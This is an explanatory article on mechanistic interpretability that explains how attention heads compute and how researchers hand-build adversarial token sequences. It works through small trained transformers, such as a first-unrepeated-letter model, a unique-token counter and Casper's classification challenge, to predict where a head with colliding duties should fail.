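# Hand-built adversarial token sequences for testing attention-based classifiers

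## What an attention head computes and what counts as a constructed adversarial input

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and scores each possible answer. Current language models are transformers, and so are many much smaller models that researchers train on exercises such as finding the largest number in a list, checking whether brackets match, or naming the first letter in a string that has not yet repeated. The smaller models are simple enough for a person to take apart. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and internal values. For a few small transformers, the recovered account is detailed enough that a reader can use it to predict where the model should fail.

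A hand-built adversarial token sequence tests an explanation of how a model works. Someone studies how the model reaches its answers, writes an input on which that procedure should fail, and predicts the specific wrong answer before running the model on it. The usual target is an attention head, the unit of a transformer that carries information from one position in the sequence to another.

### From tokens to labels

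A model receives its input as tokens, which are members of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is roughly a word or a piece of one, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which splits into five tokens. Toy models are simpler because each letter, bracket or number is one token.

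A lookup table (the embedding) turns each token into a vector, and most models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model still widely used in interpretability research, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole analysis on the fact that the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Full-size transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, which transform each position's vector separately. An attention-only model has no MLP layers, so its final vector at each position is the embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads.

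At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 2 is meaningful only relative to the logits of the other answers.

Some classifiers give one label per sequence. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a reverse-engineering puzzle, supplies a two-layer attention-only transformer with 9,600 parameters. The model receives ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten symbols and must output how many different symbols there are. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a particle physics network that also gives one label per sequence. The network classifies jets, the sprays of particles from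 a collision, and the paper identifies six of its sixteen heads as the circuit that does the classifying.

Other models give one label per position. The model that finds the first unrepeated letter does this, and so do language models, which turn an input of n tokens into n sets of logits, each scoring the possible next tokens. These models normally use causal attention, so position 5 can draw only on positions 1 to 5. One string therefore contains several test cases, and the model can be right at the first six positions and wrong at the seventh. A language model can also be treated as a two-way classifier between two particular words by measuring the difference between their logits.

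### One attention head, step by step

Take a head that is computing its output at position $i$, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies each $x_j$ by another to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, is the score $s(i,j)$. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

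$$A(i,j)=\frac{e^{s(i,j)}}{\sum_k e^{s(i,k)}}$$

No weight is negative, and over all positions $j$ they sum to one.

A third learned matrix turns each $x_j$ into a value. The head averages the values, using the attention weights, then passes the average through a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. This second half is linear, so one can follow each source position separately all the way to the logits. Write $\mathrm{OV}(x_j,t)$ for the amount that the head would add to the logit of answer $t$ if it gave position $j$ its entire attention. The head's contribution to answer $t$ at position $i$ is then

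$$c(i,t)=\sum_j A(i,j)\,\mathrm{OV}(x_j,t)$$

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the second factor as $x_j W_V W_O u_t$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices and $u_t$ is the unembedding column for answer $t$.

The formula covers only the head's direct contribution, and later layers may transform the head's output further. Also, most transformers apply layer normalization to the residual stream before each layer and before the unembedding. This rescaling includes dividing the vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which is not a linear operation. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations. Ferrando and colleagues point out that it becomes linear if one treats the standard deviation as a constant. In practice, that constant is the standard deviation for the input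 being analyzed, so the split into contributions holds for that input, and another input may need a different scale.

The two factors in the formula come from separate parts of the head. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. In the first layer, $x_j$ is little more than a token's embedding, so each circuit reduces to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV table has 676 entries for a vocabulary of 26 letters, but about 2.5 billion for one of 50,000 tokens, which is too many for a person to remember.

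*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a tutorial for newcomers, contains a case where both tables are easy to read. Its author trained one-layer, single-head transformers to output the largest of two to six integers between 0 and 63. In the QK table, larger integers get higher scores, though this pattern appeared only after the author added the position vectors to the token vectors. The OV table has a bright diagonal, so each integer, if attended to, raises its own logit the most. The head therefore gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output.

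Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's effect on the logits depends only on the source tokens, not on the token at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues show that this causes errors in one-layer language models. If a single head raises the logit for "mind" after "keep … in" and for "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". They call these errors skip-trigram bugs and report seeing them often. The reasoning matters here because the errors follow from the structure of the head.

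### A fixed budget of attention

Since the weights sum to one, more attention to one token means less for the others. In the largest-integer model, every 41 in the list reduces the weight on the 46. For the same reason, $c(i,t)$ is a weighted average of the OV entries for the tokens present, so it can't fall outside their range.

Those entries can be negative. Nanda describes anti-induction heads, which attend to whatever token followed the current one the last time it appeared and lower that token's logit. He says nobody is sure why they exist. GPT-2 Small also has heads that lower the logit of the correct name in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Suppression here means any contribution that lowers an answer's logit, whether or not that answer is correct.

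A made-up example with three tokens shows what budget and suppression do together. A head attends from the last position of the string "a b c", with scores of 2 for a, 0 for b and 0 for c. The exponentiated scores are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so a gets a weight of 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, and b and c get 0.11 each. Attending to a lowers a's logit by 4 and raises c's by 1, attending to c raises c's logit by 1, and attending to b affects neither. The rest of the model adds 3 to a's logit and nothing to c's. A modified string replaces b with d, a token that scores 2 and, like b, has no effect on the logits of a or c.

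| | a b c | a d c |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the middle token | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Weight on c | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Head's contribution to a | −3.15 | −1.87 |
| Head's contribution to c | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Total logit of a | −0.15 | 1.13 |
| Total logit of c | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Model's answer | c | a |

The score of a is still 2 and its OV entry is still −4, but d took a share of the weight, which shrank the suppression of a by about 40% and flipped the answer. If c is the right answer to both strings, the model gets the second one wrong, and this error can be predicted with simple arithmetic from the scores and the OV table. Repeating a token does not increase its effect proportionally. Replacing b with a second a changes the head's contribution to a from −3.15 to −3.75, which is far from double, and no number of further copies could take it past −4.

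A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to what the head computes. In that case, many heads put the weight on a special token at the start of the sequence, which has a small value vector and so adds almost nothing to the head's output. A large attention weight can therefore have little effect, so Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the size of the value vector before they draw an attention pattern.

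### Heads that feed other heads

In the first layer, $x_j$ holds a token and its position. By the second layer it also holds whatever the first-layer heads wrote at position $j$, and second-layer heads can make use of that. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when an earlier head's output changes the keys of a later head, and so changes where the later head attends. V-composition is the case where the earlier output changes the values, and so changes what the later head carries. (There is also Q-composition, which works through the query.)

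The standard example of K-composition is the induction head. Suppose a text contains "James Bond" and later "James" again. A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token adds to the vector at "Bond" the information that the preceding token was "James". A second-layer head at the later "James" has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Bond", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Bond". Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), describes the first head as turning a feature X into prev(X), "the previous token was X", and the second as turning X into say(X). A single layer cannot do this, because at the start of the model the vector at "Bond" contains no information about the preceding token.

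In V-composition, one head moves information from a source position to a relay position, and a second head moves it on from there. The pair acts like one extra head, called a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns. The two heads' attention weights multiply, so the signal is diluted at each step. If the first head gives half its attention to the source and the second gives half its attention to the relay, a quarter of the signal arrives.

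Anyone who writes inputs for a two-layer model has to keep track of what the first layer added at each position, because the same letter in two places may have quite different keys. Even careful work on a tiny model can miss a connection between heads. Elhage and colleagues first reported that only one first-layer head was involved in significant composition in the two-layer model they analyzed. They later found a bug in the library behind the diagram, and the corrected version showed two induction heads that also rely on another head, one that attends to the last several tokens.

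### Logit attribution, ablation and patching

Logit attribution splits an answer's logit into contributions from each head or path by taking the dot product of each output with that answer's column of the unembedding matrix. Researchers often apply it to the difference between two answers' logits, so a positive contribution favours the first answer and a negative one favours the second.

To ablate a component, researchers set its output to zero or replace it with an average over many inputs, then measure how the model's answer changes. A large change is evidence that the model relied on the component, but *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that an ablation search does not show what the component's role is.

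Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another. If the second run's answer moves toward the first run's answer, the copied value carries information that affects the choice between the two answers.

Papers use the terms "ablation" and "patching" inconsistently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, reserves "patching" for values that come from a counterfactual input and "ablation" for zeros and averages, which is the usage followed below. Ferrando and colleagues note that many papers also use "ablation" for swapping in a value from another input. They warn that zeroing a head can push the model into internal states it never otherwise reaches, and that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Logit attribution does not disturb the model, but it measures only direct contributions to the logits.

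### What makes a sequence hand-built and adversarial

A hand-built adversarial sequence is a valid input, with a known correct label, that a person writes to cause an error they predicted from an account of how the model works. Typically, one head has several functions in that account, such as lowering the score of each letter that has already repeated, and the sequence overloads the head by requiring it to perform two or more of them in a way that makes them interfere with each other.

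Hand-built sequences differ from what is usually called an "adversarial example", which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The similarity makes the change count as an attack, because a picture of a panda with imperceptible noise is still a picture of a panda. In letter and bracket tasks, a small change can alter the correct label. Changing one letter in "a b a" may change the first unrepeated letter, so the author has to work out the label again for every string, but a hand-built sequence need not resemble any natural input.

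Search is the other common source of adversarial inputs. A program can follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most damage the answer, or it can try random strings until one fails. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for example, searches for adversarial samples first and then traces the failures to particular heads. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) is closer to the present subject because it tests the explanation itself. It compares each of three published circuits with the full model on inputs for the circuit's task, and picks out the inputs on which the two outputs diverge most. This is a good way to find out that an explanation is incomplete. It cannot show that the explanation is good enough to make predictions from, because the inputs are chosen by measuring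 the divergence and not by predicting it from the explanation.

A person can write an adversarial input by hand, but it counts as hand-built here only if its design came from an account of the model's mechanism. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes a study of sixteen models in which researchers added sentences that shared keywords with a question but did not contain the answer. The inputs had correct labels and the researchers had good reason to expect mistakes, but the inputs don't qualify because they weren't based on any claim about the models' internals. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked out the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, then used it to write sentences that should confuse the model. The paper concedes that the sentences are so simple that someone could have found them without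 the circuit, given enough effort. That weakens them as proof that the circuit analysis was necessary, but they still count as hand-built because the account of the mechanism came first.

Malformed inputs do not count as adversarial inputs. If the largest-integer model receives a token that doesn't represent an integer, there is no correct answer, so no output can be judged wrong. Length is a harder case. A sequence of eleven symbols has a definite number of distinct symbols, but the puzzle model's task is defined for ten, so a failure on eleven might show only that the input was unlike the training data. It is safest to stay within the format the model was trained on.

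The label of a constructed input must therefore follow from the rule of the task, not from the model's output or personal taste. The author must write down the expected error before running the model, and should name the specific wrong answer. A model with 99% accuracy fails on one input in a hundred, so anyone can collect failures by sampling, and a failure alone is weak evidence for a theory. If there are 26 possible answers and the model returns whichever of the 25 wrong answers the author named, luck is a poor explanation.

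The author must also state the mechanism: which head is involved, which of its duties collide, which tokens compete for its attention, and roughly how far the logits should move. These details make it possible to refute specific parts of the account. A matched control, which has the same surface pattern but no collision of duties, helps detect cases where the model gives the predicted wrong answer for some other reason. If the model gives the right answer to the adversarial input, some part of the account is wrong, and the author can use the stated weights and logits to decide where to start looking for the error.

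## Mapping what each head does in a model that finds the first unrepeated letter

Callum McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) is a series of puzzles, each built around a small trained transformer that readers try to reverse-engineer. The puzzles accompany ARENA, a training course whose first chapter covers interpretability, and McDougall intended them as practice more than as new research. The August model reads a string of letters. At every position it has to name the first letter that has occurred only once up to that point. The string "abacb" therefore poses five questions:

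| Position | Letters so far | Letters that have occurred once | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a |
| 2 | ab | a, b | a |
| 3 | aba | b | b |
| 4 | abac | b, c | b |
| 5 | abacb | c | c |

Once a letter repeats, it stays repeated, so the correct answer can only change to a letter that first appeared later. To find the answer, the model has to identify which letters have repeated and which of the rest came first.

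The transformer has two layers with three attention heads each. It uses causal attention and layer normalization, and has no MLP layers. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 1.0 is the first head of the second layer. The alphabet runs from a to j, and every string starts with a question mark, for which the correct output is also a question mark. McDougall trained the model on all positions at once and kept the most accurate version from 50 epochs, which is about 99% accurate.

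McDougall could have trained the model further but chose to leave some weaknesses that might make it vulnerable to adversarial examples, and suggested that such examples could help solvers understand it. The puzzle was still mainly about how the model gets answers right. A solution had to describe the heads' QK and OV circuits and give evidence for that description, but using it to construct adversarial inputs was optional.

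### How the model suppresses repeated letters

Causal attention limits where the model can store the fact that a letter has repeated. In "abacb", the vector at the first a depends only on that a and the question mark before it. Only the vectors at the second a, in position 3, and at later positions can hold the information that a has occurred twice.

Some heads in the first layer are duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. In McDougall's example, the second and third "a" in a string both attend to the first "a" through head 0.2, whose output marks each of these later copies as a repeat. In the second layer, head 1.0 attends to the marked copies and lowers the logit of "a". McDougall calls such routes negative paths.

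The mark changes the key at each repeated `a`, so head 1.0 gives those positions more weight (K-composition). It also contributes to the value that head 1.0 moves from those positions, and the OV circuit turns that contribution into a lower logit for `a` (V-composition).

If head 1.0 lowered the logit of any a it attended to, it would also penalize an a that had occurred only once, which might be the right answer. K-composition reduces this harm by keeping the head's attention low until a repeats. V-composition makes part of the penalty depend on the first layer's mark, so that part is missing when there is no repeat. Both effects still depend on head 1.0's attention weights, which sum to one, so a repeated a that gets a small share of the attention will get a small penalty, even if the first layer has marked it clearly.

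### How it boosts early letters

Suppression alone can't determine the answer. At position 4 of "abac", both b and c have occurred once, but the correct answer is b. McDougall also found positive paths, which raise the logits of letters likely to be the first unrepeated one.

The mapping starts with first-layer heads that attend to early letters different from the letter at the current position. Being early and being different are both evidence in a letter's favour. This is clearest at the second position, where the first letter is the correct answer if and only if the second letter differs from it. If a sequence begins with "c" and then "a", the "a" position attends back to "c" and in effect records that "c" appeared early and was not repeated at this position. Later letters do the same, each weakly. A second-layer head then attends weakly to many of these positions and adds up their evidence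 for "c".

This evidence can go out of date. In "cac" the correct answer at position 3 is a, because c has repeated. But the vector at position 2 still contains the evidence for c, since causal attention prevents the third letter from changing it. The positive path can therefore keep supporting c, and the negative path has to outweigh it. The model adds up the evidence for and against each letter and outputs the letter with the highest total, rather than keeping a list of unrepeated letters and removing those that repeat.

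### The division of letters among heads

The three second-layer heads divide the ten-letter alphabet among them, each boosting and suppressing its own letters. Head 1.0 handles a and c, head 1.1 handles d, e, f and j, and head 1.2 handles b, g, h and i. McDougall remarks that one might have expected a more even split, such as 3-3-4, to work better than 2-4-4. The split found in training works, but a transformer of this size could have implemented a better algorithm in many ways.

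The correct answer at the last position of "abacb" is c. The second a carries a mark from the first layer, so under this division head 1.0 should attend to it and lower the score for a. The second b is the current position, so head 1.2 should attend to it and lower the score for b. Head 1.0 should also supply the evidence for c, so it would have to lower a and raise c with a single set of attention weights.

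The first-layer heads also treat letters differently. The path through head 0.2 and then head 1.0 lowers a and raises c. The label "duplicate-token head" doesn't fully describe head 0.2, because its QK table has a separate entry for every pair of letters. The table can have a high score for a attending to an earlier a, which is evidence of a repeat, and a moderately high score for other letters attending to an earlier c, which is evidence of an early letter that other letters have not repeated. The path's OV table then has a negative entry for a and a positive one for c.

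To put this in symbols, let $p$ be a first-layer head and $q$ a second-layer head, and let $\mathrm{OV}_{p\to q}(x_j,t)$ be the amount that the token at position $j$ would add to the logit of answer $t$ if both heads gave it their full attention along the way. The path's contribution at position $i$ is

$$c_{p\to q}(i,t)=\sum_k A_q(i,k)\sum_j A_p(k,j)\,\mathrm{OV}_{p\to q}(x_j,t)$$

where $k$ runs over the relay positions between the source and the destination.

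The negative half of this path is easy to see and the positive half is not, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the entry for a is −10 and the entry for c is +10. In one string, the second a gives 90% of its attention in head 0.2 to the first a, and head 1.0 gives 60% of its attention to the second a. The path changes a's logit by 0.9 × 0.6 × (−10), or −5.4. In another string, c comes first and five different letters follow. Each of the five gives 20% of its attention in head 0.2 to c, and head 1.0 gives 15% of its attention to each of the five. The path then adds 5 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, to c's logit. That is enough to decide between two close candidates, but no attention weight in the second string is above 20%, and someone looking at a plot of the attention patterns could easily mistake these weights for noise.

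Head 1.0 also suppresses c, but this path raises it, so the suppression must reach head 1.0 by another route, either through a different first-layer head or directly from the embedding. A map with only the labels "0.2 detects duplicates" and "1.0 suppresses them" would leave this out and lead to wrong predictions for strings in which c repeats.

### Building a table of duties

Attention patterns are the natural place to start, because a strong duplicate-token head is visible in them and can also be measured. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in a sentence, used a "duplicate score". The researchers fed the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and averaged the attention that each token in the copy gave to its earlier occurrence. Two of the heads they had already identified as duplicate-token heads from the name sentences,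 0.1 and 3.0, had scores among the top three in the model.

A third, head 0.10, did not show up in this test. The researchers found that, on ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token but attended to the earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name. The test averaged over random tokens, so it missed behavior that occurs only on some of them. The same mistake would be easy to make with the letter model, since head 0.2 could score modestly over the whole alphabet while detecting nearly every repeated a. It is therefore more useful to report a separate score for each of the ten letters.

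OV tables show how attention affects the answer. Elhage and colleagues obtain them by expanding the product of an attention-only model's layers into a sum of end-to-end paths. The letter model has 16 paths: the direct path from embedding to unembedding, six paths through a single head, and nine through a first-layer head followed by a second-layer head. Each path has a 10-by-10 table of letters, and the diagonal entries give each letter's effect on its own logit. The 16 diagonals contain 160 numbers, few enough to print on one page and color by sign, roughly as McDougall did. This makes it easy to see how the letters are divided among the heads.

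This expansion treats the attention patterns as given. K-composition acts by changing those patterns, so it doesn't appear in the OV tables, and finding it requires separately examining what raises the keys of repeated letters. Layer normalization also rescales each input differently, so the tables are a better guide to the sign and relative size of an effect than to its exact size on a new string.

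Logit attribution then combines the tables with the attention weights on actual strings. McDougall took a string that starts with c, where c is the correct answer for much of the string, and computed how much each path contributed to c's logit. The largest positive contributions came from the paths with the largest positive entries for c in the OV plot. This supports the map, but the evidence is only partly independent because the attribution is calculated using the OV entries. The check does show that attention on a real string sends c along those paths.

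Ablation tests whether the model needs a head for the letters assigned to it. Replacing head 1.0's output with its average over many strings should cause errors where the model has to suppress or boost a or c, but should barely affect strings made up of the other eight letters. If strings without a or c also started to fail, the letter assignments would be wrong or incomplete.

The outcome is a table of heads, letters and duties. For the parts of the letter model described so far, it looks like this:

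| Head | Letters | Duty | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | a | Mark later copies as repeats | Strong attention from each later a to the first a |
| 0.2 | c | Record an early c at positions holding other letters | Weak attention to c from many positions |
| 1.0 | a, c | Suppress each letter once it has repeated; boost it when it is early and unrepeated | Negative and positive paths for a and c |
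| 1.1 | d, e, f, j | The same for its four letters | Negative and positive paths for those letters |
| 1.2 | b, g, h, i | The same for its four letters | Negative and positive paths for those letters |

A complete table would also have rows for heads 0.0 and 0.1 and would split every row by letter. The split helps in writing adversarial strings because it shows which letters share a head. Suppressing "a" and suppressing "c" are separate tasks for head 1.0, and a string can require both at the same position. A different head, with its own attention distribution, suppresses "b".

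AI systems can now do a good part of this mapping. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 84 small transformers whose algorithms are known because their training forced them to follow a given program. An AI agent examines one component at a time, forms a hypothesis about its role, and tests it by ablation or patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another. The best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role for 79% of the 163 components, though from only five options, such as "aggregator". Written descriptions of what each component did were less reliable, and the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses from their observations. They more often went wrong afterwards, by planning an incomplete test,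 running code that failed, or never reaching a conclusion.

Newer models can find some heads without running the network. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the middle layers of three character-level language models and a Python sandbox for analyzing them. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one that measurements had identified. When asked to name the language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had learned Python code and another had learned Japanese in Roman letters. That answer seems to have come from Claude's expectations of what such models usually learn.

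### When there are no duties to map

A gap between the mechanism and the task also appeared in a challenge that Stephen Casper set in February 2023. Casper was worried that interpretability researchers mostly study models and tasks chosen because they are easy to explain, so he trained two networks on secret labelling rules and asked others to recover the rules. The second network was a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and an MLP layer. It takes a pair of integers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112, followed by a constant third token, and assigns each pair to class 0 or class 1.

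Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, later published the rule. It starts from a total of zero and changes it in four steps:

- add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$;
- subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$;
- round $x^{1.5}$ down to a whole number, take its remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5;
- add 5.5 if $y < 133 - x$ and the total is below −3.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. On a grid with $x$ running down and $y$ running across, the first two conditions produce curved boundaries. The third depends only on $x$ and jumps from one row to the next, so it produces irregular horizontal bars. Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labeled about 97% of the other half correctly.

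Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who solved the challenge, first looked for patterns in the attention heads and found none that they could interpret. They then fixed each head's attention weights to their average over all pairs. The network gave the same label as before for 92.9% of pairs. With fixed weights, the heads still move information about $x$ and $y$ to the last position, but in proportions that no longer depend on the input.

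With the proportions fixed, the vector at the last position is the sum of one learned vector for $x$, one for $y$, and a constant. The network outputs class 1 when this vector's values along two directions pass certain thresholds, and the MLP layer does little more than combine the two conditions. The solvers found no formula for these values. They concluded that the network had largely memorized the shapes on the grid and filled in the gaps between training points, and that nobody could reasonably be expected to work out Casper's rule from its weights. Casper agreed that the case was strong and declared the challenge solved, with an asterisk because the solution did not contain the rule.

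There are few ways to build an adversarial sequence for a network like this. Overloading a head usually relies on tokens competing for its attention, but here the attention hardly needs to respond to the input. The input also always has three positions, the third of which never changes, so an attacker can't add tokens to draw attention away from the important ones.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later analysis, disputes part of this picture. It argues that the network learns a pattern of labels for each row of the grid, and that attention plays a part in this. It also reports that some of the eight heads matter more than others. If head 2 keeps its real attention pattern and the other seven are averaged, agreement with the original network rises from 92.9% to 97.1%. Keeping the real patterns of both heads 2 and 4 raises it to 98.9%. Keeping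 only head 4's gives 95.4%, and keeping only one of the other six makes almost no difference. A simple linear classifier applied to the vector just after the attention layer recovered the input $x$ every time and the input $y$ in 78% of cases.

The analysis suggests that head 2 carries a noisy version of $y$ to the last position, and that the noise keeps the network from learning exactly where the label changes within a row. I find this correction plausible.

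However, head 2 still has only one known function, and an input can make a head's functions conflict only if the head has at least two.

The two accounts also show how hard it is to check such a map. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested theirs with causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The full network's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to about 94%. The rival analysis points out that if the new account is right and the old one wrong, a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. Its author is no more certain of the new account, and Casper, replying in the comments, called the differences between the two an interesting case study.

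Casper's retrospective lists making new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs as one of three ways to evaluate interpretability tools. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did this by predicting that, if varying attention only perturbs the values slightly, the version with fixed attention should go wrong mainly on pairs close to one of the two thresholds. They plotted the misclassified pairs and found them there. Casper still wanted to know why the original network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries when it had learned the irregular bars so well, and thought the rival analysis came a little closer to an answer.

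## Choosing a head whose duties can collide

Trained transformers usually have more behaviours than heads, so many heads have several duties. The letter model, for example, divides ten letters among three second-layer heads. Shared heads are therefore easy to find, but many are poor targets, because a constructed input can exploit the sharing only if it makes one duty interfere with another. In some models, the duties are so well separated that this seems not to happen.

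### Errors forced by separate QK and OV tables

The skip-trigram bugs that Elhage and colleagues found are the simplest kind of interference. A skip-trigram consists of a source token earlier in the text, the current token, and a candidate for the next token, as in "keep … in mind". Ideally, a model could adjust the logit for every such triple separately. A single head can't do this, because it represents the triple as a product of two factors:

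$$f(a,b,c)=f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

Here $a$ is the source, $b$ is the current token, and $c$ is the candidate. The first factor, the attention weight, does not depend on $c$, and the second, the OV entry, does not depend on $b$.

Suppose that "in" gives 50% of its attention to "keep", and "at" gives it 40%. Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would add 6 to the logit of "mind" and 8 to the logit of "bay". With these invented numbers, the head contributes the following:

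| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| keep … at | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The head favours "bay" in both rows, but "bay" is right only in the second. Changing an attention weight would multiply a whole row by a constant, and changing an OV entry would multiply a whole column. So no choice of weights can raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" while leaving the other two cells at zero. Two heads could do it, one for each idiom, but a model with thousands of idioms and a dozen heads has to use the same head for many idioms.

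Other parts of the model can hide the error. The direct path from "in" to the output might lower the logit of "bay" enough for "mind" to score higher, but it would then lower "bay" after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues thought the sharing probably helped the model on balance, but they left open how much the bugs hurt it.

The factored form also leaves out the effect of other tokens. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* objects to treating one-layer attention models as sets of skip-trigrams. This matters because the softmax makes the attention from "in" to "keep" depend on all the other tokens present, so an attacker can shrink the first factor by adding tokens that compete with "keep" for attention, without changing either word.

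In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how removing individual connections from a one-layer transformer with four heads changed its loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Their results partly answer the question of how much interference harms a model. On the direct path, the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions" more than any other, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection seems to be a side effect of compressing a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens into vectors with 256 entries. They also found other harmful connections, some of them large, but the connections that most affected the model's predictions were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six types of connection, the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

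The same model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" even though none of its three main paths ranks the final "E" first. The attention path ranks "ely" first, the MLP path "ATION" and the direct path "Mrs". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

These measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they don't limit the damage an input written to cause it can do. They also cover only single connections, and the one from "IN" to "utions" doesn't go through an attention head. But they do suggest that an attacker needs both a bad entry in a table and an input that keeps the rest of the model from correcting the mistake.

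### A counter whose duties do not meet

Bau Lab's unique-token counter has heads that each have two duties, yet it gets every count right on a held-out test set. Its input is ten letters between an opening marker and an answer marker, and it outputs the number of different letters at the answer marker. It has two layers of four heads each, with no position vectors or layer normalization. Eric Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* explains how it counts.

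Each first-layer head looks for one letter from ordinary positions and for another from the answer marker:

| First-layer head | Letter sought from ordinary positions | Letter sought from the answer marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | i |
| 1 | h | j |
| 2 | d | c |
| 3 | g | e |

Once an a has appeared, every later letter except b and f gives all its attention in head 0 to that a, and the head writes a mark for a at the later letter's position. The model counts b and f separately. The other first-layer heads do the same as head 0 for h, d and g, so the last position that holds neither b nor f has a mark for each of the four letters that has occurred. In the second layer, head 2 attends from the answer marker to this position and raises the count by one for each mark. When Enouen forced head 2 to attend there, accuracy stayed at 100%. When he forced it to attend to the first position without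 b or f instead, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

At the answer marker, head 0 in the first layer attends to i, and its output changes the query that second-layer heads use. When the string contains none of the letters c, e, i or j, this query makes head 3 in the second layer attend strongly to the opening marker, which favours low counts. Each of those letters adds a vector that points almost exactly the opposite way and cancels part of the query. The opening marker's score drops from 19.2 with none of the four letters to 11.6 with one, 8.9 with two, 6.3 with three and 3.6 with all four. As head 3 attends less to the marker, the count rises by about one per letter.

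A string can contain both a and i without overloading head 0, because a head computes a new set of attention weights at every destination. The query favours i at the answer marker and a at the ordinary positions, and the head has its full attention weight available at each of them.

Enouen then replaced each second-layer head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on strings with letters assigned to that head and stayed at 100% on strings without them. The predicted count dropped by roughly the number of different letters the head should have counted. Evidently, no other head compensates for a missing one, and Enouen describes the solution as having "zero redundancy". For the first-layer pairs, the evidence is instead that accuracy stayed at 100% when those heads were forced to attend to their assigned letters from the answer marker.

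Even duties at the same destination don't necessarily conflict, as two heads in the second layer show. Head 2 counts a, h, d and g from the answer marker, but their marks are all in one vector, so it doesn't have to divide its attention among them. Head 3 counts c, e, i and j from the same position, and all four letters shift its attention the same way, away from the opening marker.

There are ten billion possible strings, so a test set covers only a small fraction of them, and some untested string might still fail. But Enouen's account gives no way to tell which string that would be, so it offers no starting point for building one by hand.

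### A sorting model that attends to the wrong number

McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List* (2023) presents a one-layer, attention-only model with two heads. The model reads a list of different numbers and a separator, then produces the same numbers in sorted order. McDougall expected solvers to reverse-engineer the model completely and explain adversarial examples for it.

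At each number in the sorted half, the model should output the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. Its two heads attend to larger numbers, most strongly to those close to the current one, and copy them. One head covers roughly 28 to 37, and the other covers most of the rest of the number range.

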